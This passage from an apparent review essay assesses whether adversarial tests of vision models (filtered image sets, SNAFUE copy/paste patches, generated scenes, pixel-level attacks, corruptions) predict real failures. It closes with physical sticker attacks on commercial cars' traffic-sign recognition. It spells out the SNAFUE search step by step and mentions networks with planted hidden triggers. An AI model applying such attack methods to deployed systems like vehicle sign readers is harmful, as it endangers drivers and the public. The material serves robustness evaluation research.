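*Humanity's First Exam*, the set of easy questions from November 2026, used a much looser filter than ImageNet-A. Kelly and colleagues started from social-media posts about elementary mistakes by new models, identified the skills involved, and wrote new questions for each skill. They kept a question if any of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts and reviewers judged it simple, relatable and shocking for a model to fail. They then wrote variants of each question and kept those that at least one of seven models got wrong.

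Next, four people tried each original question without tools. Kelly and colleagues dropped questions that fewer than three people solved, then removed those with ambiguous wording, pictures or answers. This left 136 of 315 families of related questions. The questions involve everyday tasks, such as counting objects or reading a sign, but Google's Gemini model generated most of the pictures.

One mistake in 20 attempts is weak evidence of a blind spot. Suppose all five models answer a question correctly 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so most such questions would pass the filter even though they are easy for all five models. This may partly explain why the best current models, which came out after the questions were written, answer nearly all of them correctly on a single try, though the models have presumably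 also improved. The test for shock value adds another bias. Misreading the total on a crumpled receipt could cause more trouble in an office than miscounting coffee mugs, but reviewers may find the receipt error less surprising.

Kelly and colleagues' results on the variants suggest that the type of failure is hard to forecast. Among the 12 best models, failing one question only weakly predicted failing others in the same family, with correlations of 0.09 to 0.20. Yet different models often failed the same question. In one spatial-reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, in 78 of 108 attempts, while the other three questions produced 11 failures in total. Something about that variant is hard for many models, but "spatial reasoning" is too broad a name for it, because a forecast based on that name would also have predicted failures on the other three questions.

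### How the choice of filter affects rankings

Filtered sets can also be unfair to the models that helped to make them. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) examines sets that keep a question only if few models on a panel can solve it. If the panel has eight models and the rule keeps questions that fewer than four solve, one model's result matters only when exactly three of the others solve the question. The question is then dropped if that model solves it and kept if it fails. A model's own result can therefore lower its score on the final set but never raise it.

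Li measured this penalty by forming random panels from stored results on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. With eight models on the panel, a member scored about 4 points lower than it would have if an outside model had taken its place. With 96 models, the loss was 0.4 points. When half of an eight-model panel came from one family, other models in that family, which had not voted, also lost an average of 0.66 points compared with similar models from other families.

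*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports a similar problem with language tests filtered against one model. The filtered set could be unfairly hard for models that shared a pretrained base with the filter. On two of the tests, the strongest filters left most scores between 35% and 45%, so close together that a few answers could change a model's rank.

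Filtering does not always distort model rankings. Li also studied the exam questions that were kept in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, after filtering with eight models and a later review. Of 2,775 pairs of models, 261 changed order between the full set and the retained questions, compared with 16 to 39 for random subsets of the same size. But most of those reversals involved models close to guessing. Among the 35 models that scored at least 30% on the retained questions, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, which is no more than chance would produce. These comparisons excluded models descended from the filter models. When Li added them, 36 reversals were statistically clear, and in every one the model that fell behind descended from Llama 2, the family that had supplied four of the eight filters. A filtered set may therefore rank models reasonably well if they score clearly above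 chance and are unrelated to the filters. ImageNet-A's filters were both versions of ResNet-50, so it is a poor basis for comparing ResNet-50 with other models.

### Pasting one photograph into another

Filtering finds only what somebody has already photographed, whereas copy/paste attacks can test combinations missing from every collection. The early ones took a good deal of guesswork. A researcher would study an artificial image that affected the network strongly, guess what it resembled, and try pasting in photographs of that thing. Casper and colleagues automated the search with a method they call SNAFUE, for Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings. They applied it to ResNet18, a small ImageNet classifier. To make photocopiers come out as "printer", it works as follows:

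1. Create artificial patches with an image generator. The program adjusts the generator's internal values until a patch makes the classifier answer "printer" wherever it sits on a picture of a photocopier. This is a *feature-level* attack, because it changes shapes and textures instead of adding fine noise. The program makes 30 patches and keeps the best ten.
2. Run the patches through the classifier and record the activations in its second-to-last layer. These numbers, called an embedding, describe how the classifier represents an image. Do the same for 265,457 natural images.
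3. Find the 300 natural images whose embeddings are closest to those of the artificial patches. Skip any image for which "printer" is already among the classifier's ten likeliest answers.
4. Paste each of the 300 at random positions into 50 pictures of photocopiers, and keep the ten that raise the classifier's confidence in "printer" the most.

Closeness in step 3 is the cosine similarity of two embeddings u and v, u·v / (|u| |v|), which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The method requires no information about what the images show, and a person looks only at the final ten. In the photocopier search, those were pictures of cats.

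SNAFUE reproduced all nine successful ImageNet copy/paste attacks that Casper and colleagues knew of. They then ran SNAFUE for every ImageNet category, targeting the five categories that the classifier most often confused with that one. Of the 50,000 natural patches this produced, 6.9% changed the label to the intended one at least half the time. Many had an obvious theme. Patches showing cats made the classifier label envelopes "carton", patches showing young children made it label tandem bicycles "tricycle", and patches showing red or orange cars could produce the label "fiddler crab". The first two errors probably occurred because cats appeared with cartons, and children with tricycles, in the training photographs. The crab error seems to come from how this network represents colour and shape.

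For comparison, the researchers cut patches from the centre of real photographs of the target category. These succeeded 10.4% of the time by the same standard, only somewhat more often than patches showing something else. Some successes don't reveal a strange association. For example, some patches that made the classifier label a hippopotamus "Indian elephant" showed African elephants, and "elephant" is not much of an error for a picture that contains one.

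The results were much weaker for unrelated categories. With pedestrian detection in mind, Casper and colleagues tried to make a classifier mistake ten kinds of clothing for ten kinds of traffic object, such as a fire engine or a street sign. Only one of 1,000 natural patches worked on at least half of the pictures, while the artificial patches in the same experiment usually did. Anyone who had tested only the artificial patches would have badly overestimated how well real objects can fool this classifier. Confusions between related categories are easier to cause and often less harmful, though some are serious, such as a self-driving car mistaking a red light for a yellow one.

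A copy/paste attack adds a natural picture to a scene, usually in a place where it would not naturally appear. Casper and colleagues used square patches that covered about 15% of the picture and were placed at random. They selected the most successful patches from more than 250,000 candidates and appear to have scored them on the same 50 pictures they used to choose them, which would inflate the success rates. The method can still find real flaws. In a separate comparison, the researchers planted hidden triggers in a network and gave people nine tools for identifying them. SNAFUE and the feature-level patches worked best. This is good evidence that the method can recover a flaw known to exist, but planted triggers are made to have strong effects, and the flaws that matter in use may be subtler.

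### Generating whole scenes

An image generator can produce a complete scene without pasted edges. An early study with unusually clear numbers is by Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*. They had a generator produce realistic pictures of, say, a fly, and collected those that a ResNet-50 got wrong. A captioning model described the failures, and the generator made new pictures from the descriptions. A description z counted as a finding for label y if

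P(wrong answer | z, y) > P(wrong answer | y),

that is, if the extra detail made errors more common than they were for the label alone.

| Subject and added detail | Any serious error, before → after | Specific wrong answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Fly, on a flower | 0.48% → 4.11% | "bee": 0.0014% → 0.72% |
| Crayfish, in a net | 0.93% → 6.31% | "chainlink fence": 0.00047% → 1.73% |
| Persian cat, green background | 0.11% → 0.64% | "snow leopard": 0.00022% → 0.0032% |

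With a net in the picture, "chainlink fence" errors became more than 3,700 times as common, but they still occurred in fewer than one picture in 50. Wiles and colleagues then collected 30 real photographs for each description from Google Image Search, and the predicted mistakes appeared there too. "Chainlink fence" errors rose from zero for crayfish in general to four for crayfish in nets, and "bee" errors rose from zero for flies in general to two for flies on flowers. The samples are small, but testing on real photographs is the right kind of check.

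Error rates on generated images carried over poorly to real photographs. The classifier got 8% of flies and 18% of crayfish wrong in ImageNet's own test photographs, compared with less than 1% of the generated ones. The generator seems to have produced unusually tidy examples. It also produced too many blue crayfish, which appeared in 9% of its crayfish pictures although only about one crayfish in 10,000 is blue. Snow raised the overall error rate for Persian cats to 8.15%, far above the rate for green backgrounds, but the search missed this because the generator seldom put a cat in snow unless asked to.

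Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, avoid some of these problems by using generated pictures only as a guide to real ones. They look for photographs in which a vision-language model reports an object that is not there. For each of 380 objects, a language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might mislead the model without containing the object. One version of the search uses the descriptions directly. Another turns each description into a picture and adjusts it to minimise

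−log P(model answers "yes") − log(1 − P(detector finds the object)).

This sum is small when the model reports the object but a separate object detector does not. The program then retrieves similar photographs from ReLAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, and keeps those in which the model again reports the object and the detector does not. Finally, it retrieves more photographs similar to each of those to check whether the mistake recurs.

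For three models, the search found more than 950,000 photographs in over 19,000 groups. Some associations are easy to understand, such as reporting a fireboat in pictures of water cannons, but others are surprising, such as reporting a leopard in pictures of beads, perhaps because leopard-print beads exist. The researchers checked 3,800 of the photographs by eye and found that 5.2% did contain the reported object and 7.8% were ambiguous.

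The total is a poor measure of how common the mistakes are, because the collection is so large. *GHOST* (Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) ran the same search on 118,000 photographs from COCO, a standard research collection, using a different model and fewer objects, and found 99 failures. It then altered photographs instead of retrieving them, for example by making a banana's stem look slightly like the edge of a knife. The same model reported the absent object in 2,816 of 9,423 altered pictures, although people agreed 89% of the time that it was absent. DASH was not designed for a collection as small as COCO, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. Still, the result resembles SNAFUE's with clothing patches, where an optimised image succeeded much more often than any natural one.

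Researchers have since automated the choice of question as well. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026), a program learned by trial and error to ask questions that a model would answer wrongly. It found 126 failures, while the best simpler method found 109.

### From a finding to a forecast

The best reason to expect these failures to recur in use is that people can name the features that cause them. Before buying the classifier, a fish market that photographs its catch can search its own pictures for crayfish in nets, count them, and check the labels. It couldn't search for a pixel-level perturbation this way, because no ordinary photograph contains one. Naming a feature also lets a tester write down a forecast that someone else can later prove wrong.

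But the name may be wrong. Casper and colleagues found ten patches that made a model mistake one breed of dog for another, and could not tell whether brown fur, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds or green grass was responsible. The combination may also be so rare that it never comes up, such as a fire engine covered in envelopes. The market can at least check its own photographs to see whether the combination appears.

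It is harder to tell whether a failure belongs to the content or to the model that the tester used to find it. Several of the studies tried their failures on other models:

| Where the failures came from | Model tried next | Share that failed again |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, generated scenes (Wiles and colleagues) | ResNet-50, retrained from a different random start | 78% |
| The same scenes | Networks trained on more data | 39–53% |
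| Three vision-language models, web photographs (Augustin and colleagues) | Prismatic, with the CLIP image encoder | 60% |
| The same photographs | Qwen2-VL 72B | 18% |
| The same photographs | Llama 3.2-VL | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, altered photographs (Yazdan Parast and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 66.5% |

In the first row, only the random start of training had changed, and about a fifth of the failures disappeared. A company that retrains its classifier every few months can expect to lose some of its known failures and gain others that nobody has looked for. These models are all old, so the percentages themselves may not apply to current ones. A general tendency to say "yes" also explains some of the variation among vision-language models. Augustin and colleagues found that models which were fooled more often also tended to say "yes" more often when the object was really there.

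One remedy is to keep only the failures that several models share. Augustin and colleagues built a smaller test set from photographs that had also fooled Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL, and had two people confirm that the object was absent. Four models not used in the selection correctly answered that the object was absent in only 41% to 77% of these photographs, compared with more than 90% on an older test. PaliGemma 2, the successor to one of the models used in the original search, did worst, which fits Li's finding about related models. Failures chosen this way are more likely to occur in a product that the tester has never seen. However, the set leaves out mistakes peculiar to one model, which a buyer who has already chosen that model would most want to know about.

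## Which robustness scores track accuracy on newly collected data?

A buyer can learn about one model's weaknesses from examples of its failures, but needs a ranking to choose between models. Researchers can check a ranking without waiting for deployment by scoring many models on a robustness test, collecting new photographs, and seeing whether the models with high scores also do well on the photographs. This is only a substitute for observing real use, but it lets researchers compare attacks and natural images as tests of the same models.

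Taori and colleagues ran one of the largest comparisons of this kind, testing 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Of these models, 78 were standard, meaning they were trained on ImageNet's usual photographs without any robustness treatment. Most of the others either had some robustness treatment, such as training on images altered to fool them, or were trained on far more data. The natural test sets included ImageNetV2, which other researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and frames from two video collections.

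Among the standard models, ImageNet accuracy predicted accuracy on most of the new data very well. A linear fit explained practically all the variation on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00), 95% of it on ObjectNet, and 83% on the video collection with the noisiest results. A robustness test therefore has to improve on the already good ranking that ImageNet accuracy provides. Every standard model was less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, though people do about equally well on both sets of photographs.

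### Subtracting what ordinary accuracy predicts

To isolate the improvement, Taori and colleagues define the *effective robustness* of a model f as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test, acc₂ is accuracy on the new data, and β(x) is the accuracy on the new data expected of a standard model with accuracy x on the ordinary test. β is fit to the standard models alone, after each accuracy p is converted to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), because the points then lie closer to a straight line.

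A model can have high effective robustness and still be worse than the one it replaces. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure *relative robustness*, τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f), where f′ is the model after some treatment and f is the same model without it.

Suppose a set of new photographs halves the odds that a standard model answers correctly. A model with 80% accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, which would fall to 2 to 1, or 66.7% accuracy. A model with 60% accuracy has odds of 1.5 to 1, which would fall to 0.75 to 1, or 42.9% accuracy.

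| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Expected on new data | Observed on new data | ρ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 80% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0 | – |
| Trained against pixel-level attacks | 60% | 42.9% | 50% | +7.1 | −16.7 |
| Trained on more varied data | 80% | 66.7% | 72% | +5.3 | +5.3 |

The model trained against attacks has the highest effective robustness but misclassifies the most new photographs. A buyer would prefer the third model. Taori and colleagues say that a useful treatment should raise both effective robustness (ρ) and relative robustness (τ).

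*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) instead uses "effective robustness" to mean the ratio acc₂/acc₁. By that measure, the first two models in the table are equally robust, since 66.7/80 and 50/60 are both about 0.83.

### Synthetic scores and new photographs

Taori and colleagues tested each model on two main kinds of altered image: 38 corruptions, such as blur, simulated fog and JPEG compression, and four pixel-level attacks within tight limits. Among models other than the standard ones, the correlation with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24 for corruption scores and −0.05 for attack scores. Squaring these correlations shows that corruption scores account for about 6% of the variation in effective robustness and attack scores for well under 1%.

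A second calculation, which gives very slightly different figures for ImageNetV2, covers all the natural tests:

| Natural test | Correlation with corruption score | Correlation with attack score |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst of neighbouring frames | 0.65 | 0.84 |
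| YTBB-Robust, worst of neighbouring frames | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 |

The attack score, then, doesn't help predict accuracy on newly collected photographs once ordinary accuracy is known. In the study, training a ResNet-50 against attacks with an L∞ limit of 4/255 raised its average accuracy under attack from 21% to about 60%. But its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 rose by only 1.3 points, and its ordinary accuracy fell from 76% to 62%.

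Some individual corruptions were better predictors than the average across corruptions. Accuracy on images with altered brightness, saved as JPEG files, had a correlation of 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. But a ResNet-50 trained on such images had an effective robustness of −0.28 points, hardly different from the −0.36 of a similar network trained without them. Likewise, a network trained on images with altered colour saturation lost only 1 point of accuracy when saturation changed, compared with 12 for an untreated network, but it lost 18 points on neighbouring video frames, compared with 19. A score that helps to rank existing models can therefore stop being informative once developers train for it.

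Training on more data was the only method that helped on several kinds of new photograph, but it did not always help. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 categories gained 2.1 points of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained about 1.5. But a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million of Google's images scored −0.23. The variety of the data may matter more than the quantity, though Taori and colleagues could not confirm this. When they trained networks on fewer categories or fewer photographs per category, accuracy fell but effective robustness stayed about the same.

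### Video frames and artworks

Pixel-level robustness did carry over to neighbouring video frames. In this test, a model got credit only if it was right on a chosen frame and on up to 20 neighbouring frames that people had confirmed looked similar. Models trained against attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust.

The scores probably correlate because the two tests have the same form. An attack looks for the worst image within a small distance of the original, and the video test takes the worst frame within a short time of the chosen one. Correlations of 0.84 and 0.70 are high enough that a pixel-level test could help rank models by how consistently they label neighboring video frames.

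However, training against attacks usually reduced accuracy overall. Versions of ResNet-50 trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the standard network on the worst frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 0.7 points less accurate on the worst frames of YTBB-Robust. Their labels were still more consistent than their ordinary accuracy would suggest.

The results were better on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's categories. One network, trained on adversarial examples and built with layers that remove noise from its internal features, had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate on the artworks than the same network without these changes. AdvProp, another training method that uses adversarial examples, produced the highest accuracy on ImageNet-R of any model without extra training data, 57.8%. Taori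 and colleagues leave open why this kind of training helps with artworks.

These successes came from particular training methods. Across all the treated models, the attack score correlated only 0.30 with effective robustness on ImageNet-R, so a buyer who looked only at attack scores would often pick the wrong model. Some models trained on more data did even better, with up to 29.1 points, but their training images may have included artworks.

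### Counting the raw drop in accuracy

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) found much stronger links between synthetic and natural tests in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*. They measured robustness simply as the fall in accuracy, acc₁ − acc₂, and compared 21 models on corrupted images and on five sets of natural images, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. Robustness scores on two established corruption benchmarks had average correlations of 0.70 and 0.65 with scores on the natural sets.

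The correlation with the natural tests depended on which corruptions were used. Laugros and colleagues sorted 40 corruptions into six categories, such as blurs, colour distortions and lighting changes, according to whether training on one helped with another. Sets of six corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when they came from two categories, and 0.72 when they came from all six. For sets of twelve that covered every category, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.68 as the corruptions were spread less evenly across categories. The best selections reached 0.75. These results suggest that a tester who can use only a few corruptions should choose very different ones.

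These results do not strengthen the case for pixel-level attacks, because Laugros and colleagues did not test them. The figures for corruptions may also owe a good deal to differences in the models' ordinary accuracy. In the invented example above, where new photographs halve the odds, a standard model with 90% accuracy drops by 8 points and one with 60% drops by 17. A corruption that also halves the odds would produce the same two drops, so the two sets of drops would match perfectly even though neither model has any special robustness. Laugros and colleagues report checking that the models' ordinary accuracies were comparable, but models of the kinds they used range from 62% to 84% in Taori and colleagues' list.

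Taori and colleagues suspect the same problem in an earlier study of video, which found correlations near 0.95 between accuracy on colour changes and robustness on video. Their own correlations, which adjust for ordinary accuracy, range from about 0.1 to 0.5. The two groups cleaned their video data differently, which may explain part of the gap. The raw drop in accuracy still matters to someone running a model, who sees the errors whatever their cause. But if ordinary accuracy predicts the drop equally well, that person learns little from the corruption test.

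### The knee in ImageNet-A

Filtered natural images have a different weakness. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong, and this selection affects how other models score. Taori and colleagues plot accuracy on ImageNet-A against ordinary accuracy. Models weaker than ResNet-50 score close to 0.5%, the same as guessing among 200 categories. The line bends sharply upwards at ResNet-50's own accuracy, and beyond that each additional percentage point of ordinary accuracy brings at least 8 percentage points on ImageNet-A.

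The location of the bend suggests that the filter caused it. Weaker models tend to fail where ResNet-50 fails, so they get almost nothing right on a set made of its failures. Filtering with a stronger network would presumably have shifted the bend toward stronger models.

This limits how well ImageNet-A can rank models. It cannot separate two models below the bend, even if one is much better on everyday photographs. Above the bend it can separate models, but it magnifies the differences. Two models one point apart on the ordinary test may be 8 points apart on ImageNet-A, and a buyer who saw only the ImageNet-A scores would probably overestimate how much more reliable the better model is.

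Filtering also made ImageNet-A look harder than it was for later models. On the unfiltered sets, the first models lost less accuracy, but later models were slow to recover it. The best improvement on ImageNetV2, which was built by repeating ImageNet's ordinary collection procedure, reduced the expected accuracy loss only from 8.6 points to 7.5. Strong models quickly closed much of the gap on ImageNet-A, which was built by searching for failures.

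The same thing happened with language. When researchers released SWAG, an adversarially filtered test of commonsense inference, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, Google's language model BERT scored 86%, so the 59% could no longer support a forecast of how language models would cope with everyday situations. Taori and colleagues conclude that filtering can create test sets that are hard only for a particular class of models.

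A filtered set is best read as a description of the models that existed when it was built. It can still help predict what types of failure those models and their close relatives will have. Testers can filter again for each new model, but the new scores will not be comparable with the old ones, because each set contains a different model's mistakes.

None of this shows that naturalistic findings predict better than pixel-level attacks. Taori and colleagues correlate synthetic tests with natural ones, but not natural tests with one another. Attack scores failed to predict effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, and the study does not establish whether effective robustness on ImageNet-A predicts it. Taori and colleagues also report that robustness treatments of all kinds made little difference on ImageNet-A.

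### From the nearest error to an error rate

The theoretical case for pixel-level tests is stronger than these correlations suggest. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) connects the distance to the nearest error, which an attack tries to find, with the error rate under random noise, which involves no attacker.

Take an image that a classifier gets right and make many copies of it, adding Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Let μ be the fraction of copies that the classifier gets wrong. For a linear classifier, the L2 distance d from the clean image to its nearest error is exactly

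d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For μ = 1% it is about −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error is 0.23 from the original image. The noisy copies are typically σ√n from the original, where n is the number of pixel values. The small images in CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, have 3,072 values, so this distance is 5.54. If 1% of random disturbances of this size cause an error, a deliberate change about 24 times smaller will cause one too.

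Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, describe the same geometry for neural networks. The boundary where a network's answer changes is far from an image in most directions but very close in a few.

The formula can also be rearranged to predict the error rate from the distance, as μ = Φ(−d/σ). If a defence doubles the distance to the nearest error, from 0.23 to 0.47, the predicted error rate in the same noise falls from one in a hundred to about two in a million. For a linear classifier and this kind of noise, a pixel-level test would predict the failure rate very well.

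Neural networks are not linear, but Ford and colleagues found that most of their test images lay close to the linear prediction. In one case, an ImageNet classifier mistook 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph for a miniature poodle. The formula puts the nearest "miniature poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. (Another attack, free to choose any wrong label, found an error at only 0.024.)

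Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that applies to every classifier. If a classifier errs on a fraction μ of the noisy copies, with μ below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A defence can therefore move errors far from typical noisy images only if it also reduces the error rate in noise, which testers can easily check by measuring accuracy in Gaussian noise. They tried several published defences that other researchers had already shown to be ineffective, and none improved that accuracy.

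Tiny changes in pixel values can make a classifier fail even when they come from ordinary software rather than an attacker. Ford and colleagues measured 57% accuracy for an ImageNet classifier on images with severe Gaussian noise. Accuracy was 10% on the public version of the same benchmark, whose images had been JPEG-compressed after the noise was added. A person can hardly see the difference between the two versions. The images were already very noisy, so saving a normal photograph would not necessarily have the same effect.

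Accuracy on noisy images is a weak guide to accuracy under other conditions. Training against attacks improved accuracy on noise and blur but made it much worse on fog and low contrast. At the most severe loss of contrast, the network trained against attacks was 55% accurate, compared with 86% for the network without that training. In Taori and colleagues' data, the correlation between effective robustness to Gaussian noise and effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs, was −0.01. For neighbouring video frames, the correlations were 0.68 and 0.51. A pixel-level test may therefore be a reasonable guide to how a model will handle sensor noise in poor light, but it may be a bad guide if the main change is that the camera has moved to a new country.

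### Vision-language models

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers that learned from ImageNet. The difference between robustness to natural variation and robustness to pixel-level attacks is even clearer in newer vision-language models, which learn from enormous collections of captioned web images. CLIP, an early model of this type, scores how well a caption fits an image. *R-TPT* (2025) reports that CLIP copes with four natural variants of ImageNet, but that pixel-level attacks reduce its accuracy on ImageNet itself to 0.1%. A forecast based on the attack score would have wrongly predicted that CLIP would be useless on new photographs.

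Training CLIP to resist pixel-level attacks can make it less accurate on other difficult images. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 vision-language models, including standard CLIP and six versions further trained against such attacks. Those six averaged 34.2% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on photographs of objects with misleading words physically attached, and standard CLIP did better on both. The SigLIP2 family was the most robust overall. Jia and colleagues suggest that more varied training data may be the reason, which would fit the earlier results for ImageNet models. However, the study compares model families on research datasets, and ImageNet-A is a problematic measure for the reasons already given.

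Ordinary accuracy may also be a less useful baseline for these models. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark with 14 visual corruptions in which robustness and accuracy were only weakly correlated. If the correlation is similarly weak under natural shifts, researchers will have trouble fitting a predictive β, and effective robustness will be harder to calculate.

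The visible size of a change is another poor guide to how much accuracy a model loses. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 models on 133 image alterations of varying kind and severity. On a test of visual understanding, a drastic reduction in brightness lowered the accuracy of nine of the models by an average of 1.6 points, while a mild blur, like looking through textured glass, lowered it by 8.1. Turning the picture upside down lowered accuracy more than 39 of the 42 corruptions did at their highest setting. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from geometric distortion and from resampling, which programs do whenever they resize an image. Engineers can therefore check how their own software resizes images. Saxena and colleagues did not test the same models on natural shifts or attacks, so their results cannot show which score would have predicted the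 others.

Training on web data also makes it harder to know which test images are new to a model. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports that vision-language models handle many common corruptions fairly well, presumably because the training images already contain them. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) similarly suggests that standard test sets for distribution shift may no longer challenge web-trained models, possibly because those models saw the test images in training. This problem may affect a well-known test set from 2019, but not photographs taken after a model's training ended.

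### From new photographs to real use

No published study appears to have compared how well pixel-level attacks and naturalistic findings predict the same set of failures in deployment. Taori and colleagues come closest in method, because they give many models both synthetic and natural tests, but they try to predict accuracy on another benchmark. Each of their photographs has one clear subject and a label from ImageNet's list, whereas a deployed system may encounter blurred scenes, objects outside the list and users who do unexpected things with its answers.

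Results from more practical datasets suggest that the difference could be large. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, took 19 network designs and trained them further on six tasks for which people had collected images with an application in mind. Among models with at least 70% accuracy on ImageNet, that accuracy barely predicted performance on the tasks:

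| Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Melanoma in skin images | 0.44 |
| Proteins in human cells | 0.26 |
| Animals in wildlife-camera photographs | 0.17 |
| Disease on cassava leaves | 0.12 |
| Eye disease in retinal photographs | 0.06 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.05 |

Restricting the comparison to good models lowers the correlations, and the trends were clearer over the full range, but buyers usually choose among good models. Another difference is the extra training, because Taori and colleagues applied their models to new data without adapting them. Fang and colleagues suspect that the source of the images also matters. Earlier work had found that models that did better on ImageNet also did better on twelve other datasets, and Fang and colleagues found that all twelve came from the web, as ImageNet did.

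A buyer who relied on the ImageNet ranking could miss that a smaller network scored slightly higher on retinal photographs. ResNet-50 reached 0.896 for agreement with clinicians, where 1 is perfect, while ResNet-152, which is bigger and does better on ImageNet, reached 0.890. Both networks were trained with larger images, more data and more varied alterations of the training pictures.

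## Do physical attacks that fool a model also fool the product built on it?

In the comparisons so far, researchers fed photographs straight into a model and checked its answers. A product has a camera in front of the model and more software behind it, so an attack that fools the model alone may have no effect on the product. Much of the evidence comes from *traffic sign recognition*, a function that reads road signs and shows them on a car's dashboard. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* that at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States offer it.

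### From a computer file to a moving car

An attacker who has computed a pattern that fools a model must then print it, and printers reproduce colours only approximately. The car's camera then records the print from changing distances and angles, in varying light. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) notes that physical attacks typically need much larger changes than digital ones to survive these distortions. A shift of one brightness step can fool a classifier that receives the image file directly, but it would probably be lost in printing.

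Larger patterns can still fool a classifier when the camera is moving. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put printed patterns on stop signs and filmed them from a moving vehicle. They took every tenth frame, cropped it to the sign and gave it to a research classifier. One pattern made the classifier give the wrong label they had chosen in every frame, and another, which looked like abstract art, did so in 84.8% of frames. The classifier was right on every frame of an unaltered sign.

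This experiment covered printing, distance and angle but left out the rest of the car. A car's software has to find the sign in a whole street scene, and outsiders rarely know which model it uses. Attackers therefore compute the pattern on a public model and hope it also works on the hidden one, a method called a *transfer attack*. After the model detects a sign, other software decides whether to change what the driver sees or what the car does.

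An error may be too brief to matter at that stage. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani (2026) put pedestrians with adversarial patterns on their clothes into a driving simulator. A single pedestrian never affected the car in ten runs. Two moving in coordination brought it to a full stop in up to half of the runs, but two standing still had no effect. According to the paper, many attacks fail in a full driving system, mainly because the vehicle's own movement makes them short-lived.

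### Thirty combinations on four cars

Wang and colleagues carried out the first large test of sign attacks on commercial vehicles. They borrowed or rented four 2023 and 2024 vehicle models from popular brands and rebuilt three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE. Each uses printed stickers to stop a system from detecting a sign. On the research models from the original papers, the rebuilt attacks worked about as well as reported, or better.

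The researchers computed each of the three attacks on two public detectors. One car could read only STOP signs, two could read only speed limits and one could read both, so there were five functions to test and 30 combinations in all. For each combination, the researchers drove past the sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. All five functions displayed unaltered signs correctly every time.

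In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack never worked. In the other two, it worked on all three drives, and both times it hid the STOP sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred to other models.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that fooled a car |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
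| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The published rates were poor predictors even of which attack would work best. FTE had by far the highest published rate and had fooled an unnamed commercial vehicle in its original paper, but it failed on all four of these cars. The average is also misleading for any particular car. Three of the cars resisted every attack, while the fourth missed the STOP sign on all three drives under one of the two versions of RP2, an attack with a published transfer rate below 20%. The same car's speed-limit function resisted all six versions of the attacks. A buyer would need to have the particular car and function tested, because neither the published rates nor the 6.67% average predicted these results.

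Three drives are too few to establish a success rate for one combination, since an attack that works half the time would still fail on all three drives one time in eight. But the 28 unsuccessful combinations add up to 84 drives without a success, so a general success rate near 50% is very unlikely. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but they counted all of each brand's sales after testing only one car model per brand.

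### Why a fake sign is easier than a hidden one

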